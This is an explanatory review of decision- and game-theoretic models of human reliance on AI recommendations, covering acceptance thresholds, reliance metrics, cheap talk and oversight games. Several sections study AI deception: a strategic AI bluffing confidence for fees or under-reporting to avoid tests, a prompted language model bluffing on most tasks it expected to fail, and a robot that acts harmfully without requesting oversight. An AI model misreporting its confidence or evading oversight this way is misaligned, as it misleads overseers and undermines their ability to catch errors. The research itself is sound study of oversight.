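# How human overseers decide how far to rely on AI recommendations: equilibrium and belief-based models

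## What does it mean to rely on an AI's recommendation to the right degree?

AI systems recommend decisions in courts, clinics, banks and law offices, and in many of these places a person makes the final decision to accept or override the recommendation. Legal requirements may forbid full automation, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* How much the recommendation helps then depends on how the person uses it. Between 2017 and 2019, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a pretrial risk score in randomly chosen cases. On average, the score made almost no difference to their decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

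Researchers predict such behaviour using decision theory, which deals with one person choosing under uncertainty, and game theory, which deals with several parties whose choices affect one another. Some models assume that everyone starts from the same probabilities, while others start from what the person actually believes about the AI, right or wrong. Comparing these models first requires an exact description of the decision and a standard for making it well.

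### The decision and its threshold

The overseer is the person with the final say. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) breaks a decision like hers into parts. She must act without knowing the state of the world, such as whether a flight will be late. She receives a signal, which is information correlated with that state. Here, the signal is the AI's recommendation together with what she can see of the case herself. She then chooses an action, and a scoring rule assigns a score to each action in each state. Her prior is the set of probabilities she gives the possible states before she receives the signal. Bayes' rule turns the prior into her posterior, the probabilities after the signal, using how often such a signal occurs in each state. A rational overseer takes the action with the highest expected score under her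 posterior.

Suppose a task done right is worth 10 points and a task done wrong is worth nothing. If the overseer does the task herself, she loses 4 points but is certain to succeed, so she ends up with 6. If she accepts the AI's work, she loses 1 point and the work is right with probability p, so she ends up with 10p − 1 on average. She should accept if p exceeds 0.7, because 10p − 1 is then greater than 6. The value 0.7 is her threshold belief, the probability at which she is indifferent between the two actions.

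The threshold is well below the overseer's own success rate of 100%. She should accept work even from an AI that errs one time in five, because the effort she saves is worth more than the value lost to those errors. If wrong work does damage worth 10 on top of the lost value, the threshold rises to 0.85. If instead she succeeds only 80% of the time on her own, it falls to 0.5.

Bansal and colleagues give the general rule. They assign a reward of 1 to a correct decision and a penalty of β to a wrong one, and they subtract λ for the overseer's extra effort when she solves the task herself, which she does with accuracy a. She should accept the AI's recommendation when the probability that it is right is at least a − λ/(1 + β). Subtracting 4 from every payoff in the running example and dividing by 5 gives a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.6, so the threshold is again 0.7. The AI's accuracy therefore matters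 only on the cases where the overseer accepts, and a less accurate system can be more useful if its mistakes fall on cases she would have solved herself anyway.

The threshold can also depend on factors other than accuracy. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows the AI whenever her confidence in her own answer is below a cutoff. If others can see her using the AI and she is penalized for it, the cutoff drops, and she ignores some advice that would have made her more accurate. In the running example, a penalty of 1 for visible use of the AI would raise the threshold belief from 0.7 to 0.8.

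People do seem to weigh their own confidence in roughly this way, though with no sharp switch. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated their confidence in their own answer before seeing the AI's. They went on to adopt the AI's answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest of five confidence levels and 35.9% of the time at the highest. The analysis was exploratory, and the gradual decline could come from people having different thresholds as easily as from each person applying a threshold loosely.

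### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the AI's recommendation determine the decision. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, and that high trust can simply reflect a system that agrees with its user. They argue that trust questionnaires do not measure whether people relied on the AI in the right cases.

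If an overseer and the AI would have given the same answer, her final decision does not show whose answer she followed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that she follows the AI when their answers differ. To identify these cases, many experiments ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

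### Grading by outcome

The most common standard for good reliance is based on the outcome of each case. Accepting a wrong recommendation counts as over-reliance, rejecting a right one counts as under-reliance, and anything else is appropriate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, still defines appropriate reliance this way and measures it by how often lawyers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

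There is little agreement on labels, even among researchers who grade reliance by outcome. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, sees correct advice and switches to it. Raees and Papangelis compare three schemes in which this event is "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance", respectively. Ten of their 22 studies used the first scheme, ten the second and two the third.

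The deeper problem is that the overseer does not know the outcome when she decides. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 tasks in the running example and she cannot tell which 80, then p is 0.8 for each task. This is above her threshold, so she should accept each recommendation.

| What the overseer does | Total payoff | Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 700 | 20 | 0 |
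| Accepts half, picked at random | 650 | 10 | 40 |
| Does everything herself | 600 | 0 | 80 |

The overseer in the first row made the best available decision in all 100 cases, but outcome grading counts 20 of them as over-reliance. A manager could halve that number by having her reject half the recommendations at random, but this would lose 50 in value. The opposite mislabelling occurs when the AI is right on only 60 of the 100 cases. She should then do everything herself, for a value of 600 rather than 500, but outcome grading counts 60 cases as under-reliance.

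Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the same objection with a pair of loan applications. The two files are identical, and the AI gives both the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome makes it appropriate to follow the AI on one file and inappropriate on the other, although nobody could have told them apart. They prefer to grade the strategy: reliance is appropriate if the overseer accepts when she can expect the AI to do better than she would. (Once effort has a price, as in the running example, "better" has to mean a higher payoff, not a higher chance of being right.)

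Outcome counts can also lead researchers to misdiagnose a whole experiment. In many studies, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests that they should have followed the AI more often. But Guo and colleagues note that when researchers grade the same decisions by outcome, most of the loss appears to come from accepting wrong recommendations, which would imply that people should follow the AI less.

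The older standard still has an advantage because it needs only a record of answers and outcomes, not a theory of what the overseer knew. For some tasks, she can also easily check whether the AI is right before she decides. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI highlights a path through a maze. Anyone can trace the path to see whether it reaches the exit, so a person who accepts one that runs through a wall has made a real mistake. The two standards give the same result in such cases because the overseer could have known beforehand whether the AI was right. They differ when she has only probabilities to go on, as when predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested.

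### A rational agent with the same information

Guo and colleagues provide a way to grade the strategy by calculation. They imagine a rational agent who sees the facts of the case, the human's own answer and the AI's answer, and must choose one of the two answers. The agent knows how often each is right in cases of each kind, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises the expected payoff. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which the agent picks the AI's answer. People over-rely if they pick the AI's answer more often than the agent does, and under-rely if they pick it less often. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adopted this benchmark in 2025, on the grounds that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information a person has at the time.

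A person may accept the right number of recommendations but choose the wrong ones, so the level of reliance alone reveals little about the quality of the decisions. Guo and colleagues separate accepting the wrong number from accepting the wrong ones by calculating the most the rational agent could have earned at the person's level of reliance. Reliance loss is the difference between that amount and the most the agent could have earned at any level, and discrimination loss is the difference between that amount and what the person earned.

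In the running example, suppose that 50 of the 100 tasks are routine and 50 are unusual, and that the overseer can tell them apart. The AI is right on 90% of the routine tasks and 50% of the unusual ones. Doing the task herself takes the place of the human's own answer. The overseer earns 600 if she accepts everything and 600 if she accepts nothing. The rational agent accepts the AI's recommendations on the routine tasks and does the unusual ones herself, which earns 700, so sorting the tasks properly adds 100.

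One overseer accepts half of the recommendations, as the rational agent does, but picks them without regard to the kind of task. She earns 600 on average, 100 less than the rational agent. Her level of reliance is perfect, so the whole loss comes from poor discrimination. Another overseer accepts the recommendations on all the routine tasks and on 20 of the unusual ones. She earns 660, the most anyone could earn by accepting 70 recommendations, so her loss of 40 comes entirely from over-reliance.

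The distinction changed the interpretation of at least one well-known experiment, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did accept its recommendations more often than the rational agent would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting recommendations in the wrong cases. Telling people to trust the AI less would have helped little, whereas helping them spot the questions on which it tends to fail might have helped a good deal.

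Calculating the benchmark requires more data than counting outcomes. The researcher needs the answer the person gave before seeing the AI's, and an estimate of how often the AI is right in similar cases. When each case is a text that never repeats, Guo and colleagues can only give an upper and a lower estimate of the ideal.

### Whose beliefs?

Guo's rational agent also knows how reliable the AI truly is, which a real overseer may not. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time but the overseer believes it is right only 60% of the time. She does every task herself and earns 6 when she could have earned 7 on average. She under-relies relative to the benchmark, even though she chose correctly given her beliefs. Hullman and colleagues call this kind of shortfall prior loss and distinguish it from the losses that arise when a person misreads the signal, updates badly or picks the wrong action for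 her beliefs.

Experiments often leave people to form such beliefs themselves. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a rational agent to work out the best answer. In the other 29, participants who seem biased may be responding sensibly to a different guess about the AI.

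Game theory usually handles such guesses by giving each player a type, which is what the player privately knows about itself. Suppose a vendor's AI is either strong, and right 90% of the time, or weak, and right 50% of the time, and only the vendor knows which. If the overseer's prior puts equal weight on the two types, p is 0.7 and she is indifferent between accepting and overriding. If she then sees the AI get one earlier task right, her probability that it is strong rises from 50% to about 64% and p rises to about 0.76, so she accepts. If she instead sees it get that task wrong, p falls to about 0.57 and she overrides.

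The vendor has beliefs too, including beliefs about hers, and she may have beliefs about those. In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to put such a situation into a form that can be solved. The usual version assumes a common prior, a single probability distribution over types that all the players start from, so that they differ only in their private information. It also assumes that the prior and the rules of the game are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the same thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while thinking that nobody else does. Once a student says it aloud, they all know that the others know.

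A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, each of which is best for its player given the others' strategies and the player's beliefs about types. Suppose the vendor earns a fee whenever the overseer accepts, and the common prior is 60% that the AI is strong. Both types of vendor then offer their work, so the overseer learns nothing from the offer. Her p is 0.74, and she accepts. Neither side can gain by doing something else, so this is the common-prior prediction. If the overseer herself puts the chance of a strong AI at 40%, her p is 0.66 and her best response is to override every time. This subjective-belief prediction is the opposite of the common-prior one, although she is equally rational and faces the same payoffs in both.

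Harsanyi defended the common prior by arguing that apparent differences in people's priors should come from differences in information that the model leaves out, and that the modeller should add this information. The assumption also constrains the modeller, who could otherwise explain anything the overseer does by choosing her beliefs to fit. Whether rational people must end up with shared beliefs is a separate question, and the theorems that address it have their own conditions. A common prior can still be wrong, but most applied models also assume, without comment, that the shared belief is true.

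On the other side, *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that common knowledge belongs to ideally rational people who differ in kind from ordinary ones, and that theories about them do not predict what ordinary people will do. On that view, an equilibrium with a common prior could still serve as a standard for judging the overseer, as Guo's rational agent does, but a forecast of her behaviour would have to start from her actual belief of 40%. Using that figure requires measuring it, which is worthwhile mainly when her belief and the shared one fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

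## When should an overseer believe an AI that has its own objective?

In the vendor example, both types of AI offered their work, so the overseer learned nothing about quality from the offer. AI systems often also report how confident they are. If the AI or its maker gains when she accepts, she has to ask what the AI would have reported if it had expected to fail. In equilibrium models with a common prior, the AI chooses its report. Solving such a model shows which reports serve the AI's objective and what an overseer who understands that objective should conclude from each one.

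### What a costless message can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and the receiver cannot verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After getting the message, the receiver picks an action on the same scale. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to exceed the number by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal, and both know b.

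Suppose an AI knows what share of a budget a repair needs, and its maker does best if the overseer spends 0.12 more than that. If the overseer took exact figures literally, the AI would add 0.12 to each one. A vaguer message can still be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the AI reports only whether the share is below or above 0.26, and the overseer spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. When the true share is exactly 0.26, the AI's ideal is 0.38, halfway between those two amounts, so it is indifferent between them. Below 0.26 it prefers 0.13 and above 0.26 it prefers 0.63, so it has no reason to report the wrong range.

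The AI's messages can be more precise when its bias, b, is smaller. The most informative equilibrium has seven ranges when b is 0.01, four when it is 0.04 and three when it is 0.08. Each range is longer than the one below it by 4b, so the AI's messages are vaguest about high values, the direction in which it wants to exaggerate. Once b reaches 0.25, the only equilibrium has a single range, so the message conveys no information.

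An overseer of a real system seldom knows its bias, or even whether it has one. She may also work with the same AI again and learn from how it performs.

### Two unknowns: honesty and ability

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) adds both features. Each task is either easy or hard for the AI, which sees which kind it faces and reports high or low confidence. In the running example, the AI succeeds with probability 0.9 on an easy task and 0.3 on a hard one. The AI's type consists of its ability, which is the share of tasks that are easy for it, and whether it is honest or strategic. An honest AI always reports the truth, while a strategic AI sends whichever report maximises its fees. The strategic AI earns 1 whenever the overseer accepts its work, whether or not the work is right.

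The overseer knows neither part of the type, but her priors about both are common knowledge. If she accepts the AI's work, she finds out whether it was right, but if she does the task herself, she learns nothing about how the AI would have done. Arghal and colleagues also assume that she considers only the current task, so she never accepts in order to learn. Her payoffs are the same as before, so her threshold belief is still 0.7. If she could see which tasks were easy, she would accept the AI's work on those and do the rest herself.

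Take the last task the two will share, when the AI has no reputation left to protect, and let its expected ability be 0.6. If the overseer accepts high reports and rejects low ones, a strategic AI reports high every time. Out of 100 such tasks, 60 are easy and all of them produce high reports. The other 40 produce a high report only if the AI is strategic. If h is her probability that it is honest, this adds 40(1 − h) high reports on average. The trust index is the ratio of the two:

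trust index = 60 / [40(1 − h)] = 1.5 / (1 − h)

It gives the odds that a high report comes from an easy task rather than a bluff (a high report on a hard task).

She should accept a high report if it raises the chance of success to at least 0.7. If a share s of high reports come from easy tasks, that chance is 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s), which reaches 0.7 when s is two thirds. The odds that a high report comes from an easy task must therefore be at least 2 to 1. These odds are 1.5 / (1 − h), where h is the probability she assigns to the AI being honest. They are at least 2 when 1 − h ≤ 0.75, so she should accept a high report only if h is at least 0.25.

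| Probability that the AI is honest | Trust index | High reports per 100 tasks | Chance that a high report leads to success | Total payoff from accepting high reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.67 | 96 | 0.675 | 576 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 90 | 0.70 | 600 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 80 | 0.75 | 640 |
| 0.80 | 7.5 | 68 | 0.83 | 688 |
| 1.00 | no limit | 60 | 0.90 | 720 |

The overseer earns 600 by doing every task herself, so she does better without the AI when she believes the probability that it is honest is below 0.25. In this region, which Arghal and colleagues call distrust, she rejects the AI's work in every equilibrium, whatever it reports. Above 0.25 is the region of conditional trust, where there is an equilibrium in which she accepts high reports and rejects low ones.

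A third region, blind trust, requires a more able AI. If expected ability is 0.75, the AI succeeds on 75% of tasks, which is enough for the overseer to accept without any report. As long as she puts the probability that the AI is honest at 0.6 or less, there is an equilibrium in which she accepts everything. The strategic AI earns its fee whatever it reports, so it may send low reports on easy tasks, and a low report then gives her little information about the task. Above 0.6, blind trust is no longer an equilibrium, because a low report is too likely to be a true warning for her to ignore.

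### Why the strategic AI does not report honestly

Suppose the overseer expects even a strategic AI to tell the truth. She accepts every high report, and because one easy task in ten fails anyway, she attributes any failure to bad luck. The AI can then report high on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no reputation if the work turns out wrong. If it truthfully reported low, it would forgo the fee and lower her estimate of its ability. The AI therefore does better by lying when she expects the truth, so honest reporting by the strategic type is never an equilibrium.

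Arghal and colleagues prove this for a two-round game. For the first round, they assume that the players do not end up in a final-round equilibrium when another would be better for both. Without this assumption, truthful reporting is still possible in the first round, but only where the AI is indifferent between its two reports.

The prospect of a second round restrains the AI if the overseer's trust is easy to lose, but not if she would still rely on the AI after a failure. Suppose the AI's ability is either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability, so that its expected ability is still 0.6. If she is initially 80% sure that the AI is honest, and a dishonest AI would always bluff, one failure after a high report lowers her confidence to about 41%. She would still accept the next high report. Bluffing therefore doesn't put the next fee at risk, and a dishonest AI bluffs on every hard task, however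 much it values that fee.

If the overseer starts at 50% and the AI always bluffs, a failure ends her trust. A bluff then earns one fee now and loses the next one with probability 0.7, the chance that a hard task fails. The AI still bluffs every time if the current fee is worth more to it than 0.7 of the next. If it puts more weight on the future, it bluffs on two sevenths of its hard tasks, or about 29%. At that rate, a failure leaves the overseer exactly indifferent between relying on the next high report and not, and she sometimes relies on it. With other payoffs, she can expect so much bluffing that even a success after a high report doesn't preserve her trust.

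In this example, a strategic AI bluffs more when the overseer has a higher opinion of it, because she is then more willing to blame bad luck rather than the AI. A good reputation therefore does not imply that the AI's reports would be accurate if it were strategic.

### Reporting low to avoid a test

The overseer sees how the AI performs only when she accepts its work, so an AI that expects to fail can protect its reputation by getting her to reject it. As long as she accepts high reports and rejects low ones, this motive makes the AI more truthful, since a low report about a hard task is true. Under-reporting, which means sending a low report about an easy task, can benefit the AI only if the overseer treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one.

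There are equilibria in which the AI's report conveys no information, but only if the overseer thinks the AI is honest with probability below one half. Honest AIs report high on easy tasks and low on hard ones, so strategic AIs must outnumber them to offset that pattern. Suppose the probability of honesty, h, is 0.25, and the strategic AI reports low on all easy tasks and high on a third of the hard ones. If 60 of 100 tasks are easy, there are 15 high reports from honest AIs, all on easy tasks, and 10 from strategic AIs, all on hard tasks. Of the 75 low reports, 45 are on easy tasks. Easy tasks make up 60% of both groups, so the report doesn't help the overseer tell whether a task is easy. If the strategic AI reported high on more than a third of the hard tasks, a task with a low report would be more likely to be easy than one with a high report.

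Under-reporting therefore always comes together with bluffing. In some of these equilibria the overseer accepts low reports and rejects high ones, and the AI reports high on some of its hard tasks precisely because she will reject them. The incentive to avoid a test is the same as before, but the report that achieves this has changed. (What repeated rejection does to her beliefs about the AI is a matter of its own, since it can keep a wrong belief alive.)

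### A language model in the AI's role

Arghal and colleagues tested how closely a language model behaves like their strategic AI. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and gave it its true probability of success on each task, either 0.85 or 0.15, so that a false report could not come from the model misjudging its own ability. In the prompt, they also gave the model the overseer's beliefs and payoffs, told it that it was strategic, and instructed it to maximise its fees over two rounds. A formula that updates beliefs by Bayes' rule stood in for the overseer.

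The researchers collected 3,999 reports across 100 combinations of the overseer's beliefs and the weight on the current fee. The model bluffed, reporting high confidence, on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never under-reported, sending a high report on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete. Because the prompt assigned the objective, the experiment shows how the model pursues an incentive to mislead, not how often a deployed system has one. The bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five wordings of the prompt, and the main results come from the wording that produced the least bluffing.

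The researchers calculated that, under this reporting, an overseer who takes every report at face value would lose 68% of the gains from delegation. These gains are the extra payoff that honest reports would have given her over doing everything herself. Being more sceptical would recover only 29% of the loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest.

In the first row of the table above, honest reports would add 120 to the 600 that the overseer earns alone. If she accepts high reports when h is only 0.10, she ends up with 576, which is 144 less than with honest reports. If she knows that the AI exaggerates, she can ignore it and avoid accepting bad work, which recovers 24. She cannot recover the other 120, because she still cannot tell which tasks are easy.

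Understanding the AI's strategy can hurt an overseer whose prior is wrong. Arghal and colleagues considered a population in which every AI is strategic, but the overseer assigns some probability to the AI being honest and may also be wrong about its ability. When more than 73% of the AIs have high ability, an overseer who takes reports at face value earns more on average than one who allows for bluffing, because the one who allows for bluffing rejects too much good work.

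#### What the model expected the overseer to do

At the highest weight on the current fee, there were 16 combinations in which the overseer would accept high reports even if every strategic AI always bluffed. In equilibrium, a strategic AI would have bluffed on every hard task in all 16, but the language model bluffed on only about 72% of those tasks. Because the prompt had asked the model to state the payoff it expected from each report before choosing, the researchers could look for the reason. When the overseer was certain to accept a high report, the model's figures implied an average acceptance chance of only 68%. When its reputation would have survived any failure, so that the next fee was guaranteed, the model expected to earn less than half of that fee.

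The model's choices largely followed from these mistakes. When its figures favoured one report, it sent that report 95% of the time. Across the 100 combinations, its bluffing rate had a correlation of 0.76 with a prediction built from those figures, but only 0.02 with the best response to the overseer's true behaviour. The model bluffed less than was best for it because it overestimated how hard the overseer was to convince.

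This is evidence that a player's actual expectations can predict behaviour much better than equilibrium does, even when the prompt states the other side's beliefs. But the evidence comes from the AI's side of the game, and the model wrote down its figures in the same answer as its report, so it may have fitted one to the other. When another version of the prompt asked the model directly how likely the overseer was to accept, 61% of the payoff it missed came from failing to act on its own forecast.

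### Exaggeration on a finer scale

If the AI can send only two possible reports, the overseer cannot tell a bluff from a true high report. A finer scale could let the overseer correct for exaggeration if the AI exaggerates by a predictable amount. Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 39,569 messages from eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, playing the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game, and found that the models exaggerated in this predictable way.

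The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. With a bias of 0.12, messages in that equilibrium would carry 18% of the information by the researchers' measure, while the models' messages carried 82%. These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which too often failed to produce a usable message. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number. Instructing the models to maximise their payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference.

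Some of the models could have played the equilibrium. When the researchers told them how many ranges it contained, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four did so in at most 0.5%. But using the ranges usually lowered the sender's payoff. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it already corrected for the exaggeration, and vagueness only made its guesses worse. In this benchmark, telling the truth transparently was also the profitable choice, whereas in the Confidence Game a bluff could earn a fee. The results do not show that models stay informative when vagueness would raise their payoff.

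The overseer must also know the bias to subtract it. If she believed the repair adviser was unbiased, she would overspend by 0.12 every time. A finer scale helps only if the AI uses it. In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b real multiple-choice mathematics questions and let it report any confidence from 0 to 1. It answered each question once on its own and once inside the game.

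| | Asked on its own | Asked inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Share of answers that were right | 73% | 67% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Share right when confidence was at least 0.9 | 87% | 74% |

In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1, and no fixed correction can separate the sound answers from the doubtful ones within that group. The model also got more questions wrong, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and this partly explains why its overconfidence doubled. So the fall in the confidence gap is the more direct sign that its reports had become less useful.

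### An AI that chooses whether to ask

In the models so far, the overseer always makes the final decision. But software agents and robots often act without waiting for approval, so the AI's choice may be whether to involve her at all. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this choice. At each step, an already trained system proposes an action. The AI either goes ahead or asks, and at the same time the overseer chooses to trust or to oversee. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees.

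The main result is that, under two assumptions, an AI that gains by acting on its own cannot do so at the overseer's expense. The first assumption is that the two are playing a Markov potential game, in which a single shared function tracks both players' incentives. When either player alone changes its policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as the function does. The second assumption is that the part of the overseer's value outside the shared function does not fall when the AI stops asking.

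The proof takes two steps. If the AI gains 5 by going ahead in a situation where it used to ask, the first assumption implies that the shared function also rises by 5. The overseer's value then changes by 5 plus a remainder, which cannot be negative under the second assumption, so she gains at least as much as the AI does.

The result depends mostly on its assumptions. Overman and Bayati present these as specifications that a designer should build into the system. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, and the result then follows immediately. An AI that earns a fee for accepted work does not meet the assumptions. In the running example, if the overseer accepts a hard task, the AI gains 1 while her expected payoff falls from 6 to 2.

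A weaker result applies when objectives differ only slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most d per step, and both players discount each later step by a factor γ, then the overseer can lose at most 4d/(1 − γ) when the AI gains by no longer asking. With γ at 0.99, this limit is 400d, so even a slight conflict of interest allows a considerable loss over a long task.

Overman and Bayati also show that the safe arrangement with the smallest penalty is stable when both players share a reward that penalises asking, overseeing and unsafe actions. If any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the penalty alone without making the system unsafe.

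To test whether two learners could find such an arrangement, they trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the AI and one as the overseer. Both were trained on the same reward in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and the overseer chose to oversee at 99.8% of them. At safe steps the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. The experiment shows that two learners with a common reward can coordinate without talking to each other. No person took part, so it is weak evidence about whether a human overseer would learn what to expect from the AI.

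### When both sides know something the other does not

Neither player in that game has private information, so a request for oversight reveals nothing new. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) gives both players private information. The AI knows whether its proposal is safe, and the overseer knows how much she values the possible outcomes. They still receive the same reward, and they start from a common prior about both matters.

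In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf will hold, which the operator cannot see from the floor. Given her preferences, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is safe and −840 if it is unsafe, and halting is worth 0. Under the common prior, the shelf is unsafe with probability 0.30. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none.

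Without further information, she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the grab, so she would let it go ahead. She would halt it only if she thought the probability of danger was above 430/1270, or about 0.34. Suppose the shelf is unsafe and she does not treat a request as evidence of this. Asking would cost 100 and would not change her decision. The robot can work this out from the common prior, so it carries out a grab it knows to be harmful without asking.

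The outcome changes if she and the robot both understand that it asks only when the shelf is unsafe. A request then raises her probability of danger from 0.30 to 1, and she halts the grab. The robot assigns a 50% chance to her being the type that would want to halt. Asking is worthwhile if this chance exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12. Before anyone inspects the shelf, the expected gain from this arrangement is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

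Tong's main result generalises the example to a region of avoidable harm, in which the AI knows that its action is dangerous and is confident enough that the overseer would want to stop it, but she is not worried enough to step in. This failure arises because a request has no agreed meaning, and it can occur without a conflict of interest.

#### Repeated rounds

The overseer may eventually learn of the danger anyway. In the warehouse, nine in ten grabs from an unsafe shelf topple the stack or drop the item, while grabs from a sound shelf never do either. A single accident therefore proves the shelf unsafe, but the accident itself does serious harm. When outcomes are less conclusive, the expected number of rounds before she reaches the threshold is roughly the log-odds distance between her prior and the threshold, divided by the average evidence from each round.

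The robot can also start asking before the overseer starts responding to requests. Tong considers an overseer who ignores the current request but takes it into account from the next round on. Asking whenever the shelf is unsafe is then better than never asking if the robot's probability that she would want to halt exceeds 0.12/γ. This threshold is slightly higher than before because the benefit arrives a round later. Tong leaves open which mixture of waiting and asking is best.

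#### What the common prior contributes

In Tong's failure case, the robot stays silent because it knows the operator's belief and can predict that she would not step in. If she privately put the danger at 40%, she would expect −78 from the grab and would stop it if asked. But a robot that assumed she shared the 30% estimate would still not ask.

The common prior matters less once a request has an agreed meaning. If the robot sends a request only when there is danger, the request makes the overseer certain of danger, whether she first put the probability at 5% or 30%. The two sides no longer need to agree beforehand on how likely danger is, but they need common knowledge of when the robot asks. The robot's estimate of her preferences must still be good enough to make asking worthwhile.

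In the Confidence Game, by contrast, the overseer's prior still affects her decision after the report. If she assigns honesty a probability of 0.20, she rejects a high report that she would accept at 0.30, and a strategic AI needs to know her belief to judge how much it would lose from a failure. The models differ because Tong's robot shares the operator's reward, as if the bias in the Crawford–Sobel model were zero, so it has no reason to misuse the request. If it were instead paid a fee for each completed grab, it would gain nothing by asking, and the agreed meaning of a request would not hold in equilibrium.

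## What happens when checking or overriding the AI is costly?

The operator in Tong's warehouse could oversee the robot without giving anything up. Most overseers have to spend time and attention, and some also face consequences for disagreeing with the AI. These burdens can lead an overseer to accept nearly every recommendation, even if she knows exactly how often the AI is wrong.

### The checking rule

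Suppose the overseer in the running example can also check the AI's work, which costs 1 point and tells her for certain whether it is right. If it is wrong, she does the task herself for the usual 4 points. Catching an error gains her 6 points, because she spends 4 to replace a worthless result with one worth 10. She should check if the AI's error rate times this gain exceeds the cost of checking, which here means an error rate above one in six.

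| AI's accuracy | Payoff from accepting unchecked | Payoff from checking first | Payoff from doing it herself | Final work that is right if she chooses best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 5.6 | 6 | 100% |
| 80% | 7 | 7.2 | 6 | 100% |
| 90% | 8 | 7.6 | 6 | 90% |
| 99% | 8.9 | 7.96 | 6 | 99% |

When the AI improves from 80% to 90%, the overseer stops checking. Her payoff rises from 7.2 to 8, but the share of final work that is right falls from 100% to 90%. She is better off, while anyone who cares only about the final work is worse off. (If a check cost more than 1.8 points, she would never use it, and her threshold belief would be 0.7 as before.)

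By the same rule, if a check costs 1, checking is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth at least 10 to the overseer when the AI errs 10% of the time, and at least 100 when it errs 1% of the time. If her checks catch only half of the errors, these figures double.

### Paying for vigilance

The person who checks the AI often works for an employer who bears most of the loss from a missed error and must give her a reason to check. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the "human–AI contracting paradox", in which a firm must pay more to keep people checking an AI as it becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version. In its model, the worker chooses how much effort to make, and the employer cannot observe her choice. More effort is more burdensome for her but makes her more likely to catch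 an error when there is one.

Suppose the employer pays the worker a fixed amount for each correct output. If a check costs the worker 1 and the AI errs 1% of the time, the payment must be 100, because checking raises the worker's chance of being paid by only one percentage point. The employer then pays 100 on every task, including the 99% that the AI got right. If each missed error costs the employer 1,000, checking saves 10 per task, which is more than the 1 it costs the worker. The employer still forgoes checking, because getting the worker to do it requires a payment of 100 per task.

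Yin and colleagues show that payment of this kind must grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate. They also consider any other scheme that depends only on which outputs are correct, including random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and comparisons with other workers. For a risk-neutral worker, the lower limit they prove on payment under these schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. This limit doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and it still rises without bound as the error rate approaches zero.

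The result depends on two restrictions. First, payments cannot be negative, so the firm cannot charge the worker 99 per task in advance and pay 100 for each correct output. Second, pay depends only on whether the final output is correct. If the firm instead paid 100 for each error the worker caught, it would spend only 1 per task on average.

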